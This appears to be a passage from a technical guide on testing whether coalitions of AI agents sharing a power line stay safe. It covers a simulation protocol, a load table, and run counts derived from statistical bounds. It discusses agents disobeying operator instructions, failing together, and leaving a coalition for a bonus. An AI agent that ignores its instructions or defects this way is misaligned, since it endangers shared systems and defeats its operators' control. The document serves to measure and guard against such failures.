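1. Build a simulation of the shared system in which a program can detect every unsafe state.
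2. Fix the outsiders' model version, instructions, tools and initial memory.
3. Calculate v for each number of compliant agents, from none to all, and write down the predictions before the main runs. If the agents differ, do this for each coalition instead.
4. Run the simulation with members whose safe policy is written into their software, so that they cannot depart from it.
5. Repeat the runs with members that only have instructions to follow the policy.
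6. Compare the share of safe runs with the prediction, and record each agent's actions as well as the final result.

Step 4 tests the assumption about outsiders, because the members are certain to comply. Step 5 adds the possibility that members ignore their instructions or fail to coordinate. If a coalition does well in step 4 and badly in step 5, the fault is probably with the members.

For example, suppose four identical agents share a line rated for 10 units. Each normally draws 4 units and can throttle itself to 1. The loads under two assumptions about outsiders are:

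| Agents throttling | Outsiders continue to draw 4 units | Outsiders draw 5 units once anybody throttles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the outsiders' actions are fixed, two agents should be enough to keep the line from failing. If it fails with two agents but holds with three, the outsiders have probably increased their draw, which their individual readings can confirm.

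The same example can reveal whether agents fail together. Suppose the outsiders continue to draw 4 units, and the operator instructs three agents to throttle, each of which obeys 90% of the time. The line holds if at least two obey. It therefore holds in 97.2% of runs if the agents fail independently, but in only 90% if they always fail together. In the second case, the records will show all three disobeying in the same runs.

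Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,060 runs per coalition size, or 5,300 for all five sizes, to estimate safety to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence that every estimate is within that margin. Allowing an error of 10 points reduces the total to 1,325. The runs have to cover a representative range of situations, because a thousand repetitions of one scenario mostly measure how consistently the model makes a single decision.

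Even the larger test cannot confirm that a risk is very small. If a coalition has no failures in 1,060 runs, the operator can be 95% confident only that its risk is below about 0.3%. The operator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the coalition meets a tolerance of one failure in 10,000 runs.

Finally, the operator should let members leave during some runs and give them a reason to, such as a bonus for work they can finish only at full power. If the coalition lasts for ten tasks but not for a hundred, a short test will overestimate its stability. The operator also has to repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model, since the new version may behave differently under the same instructions.
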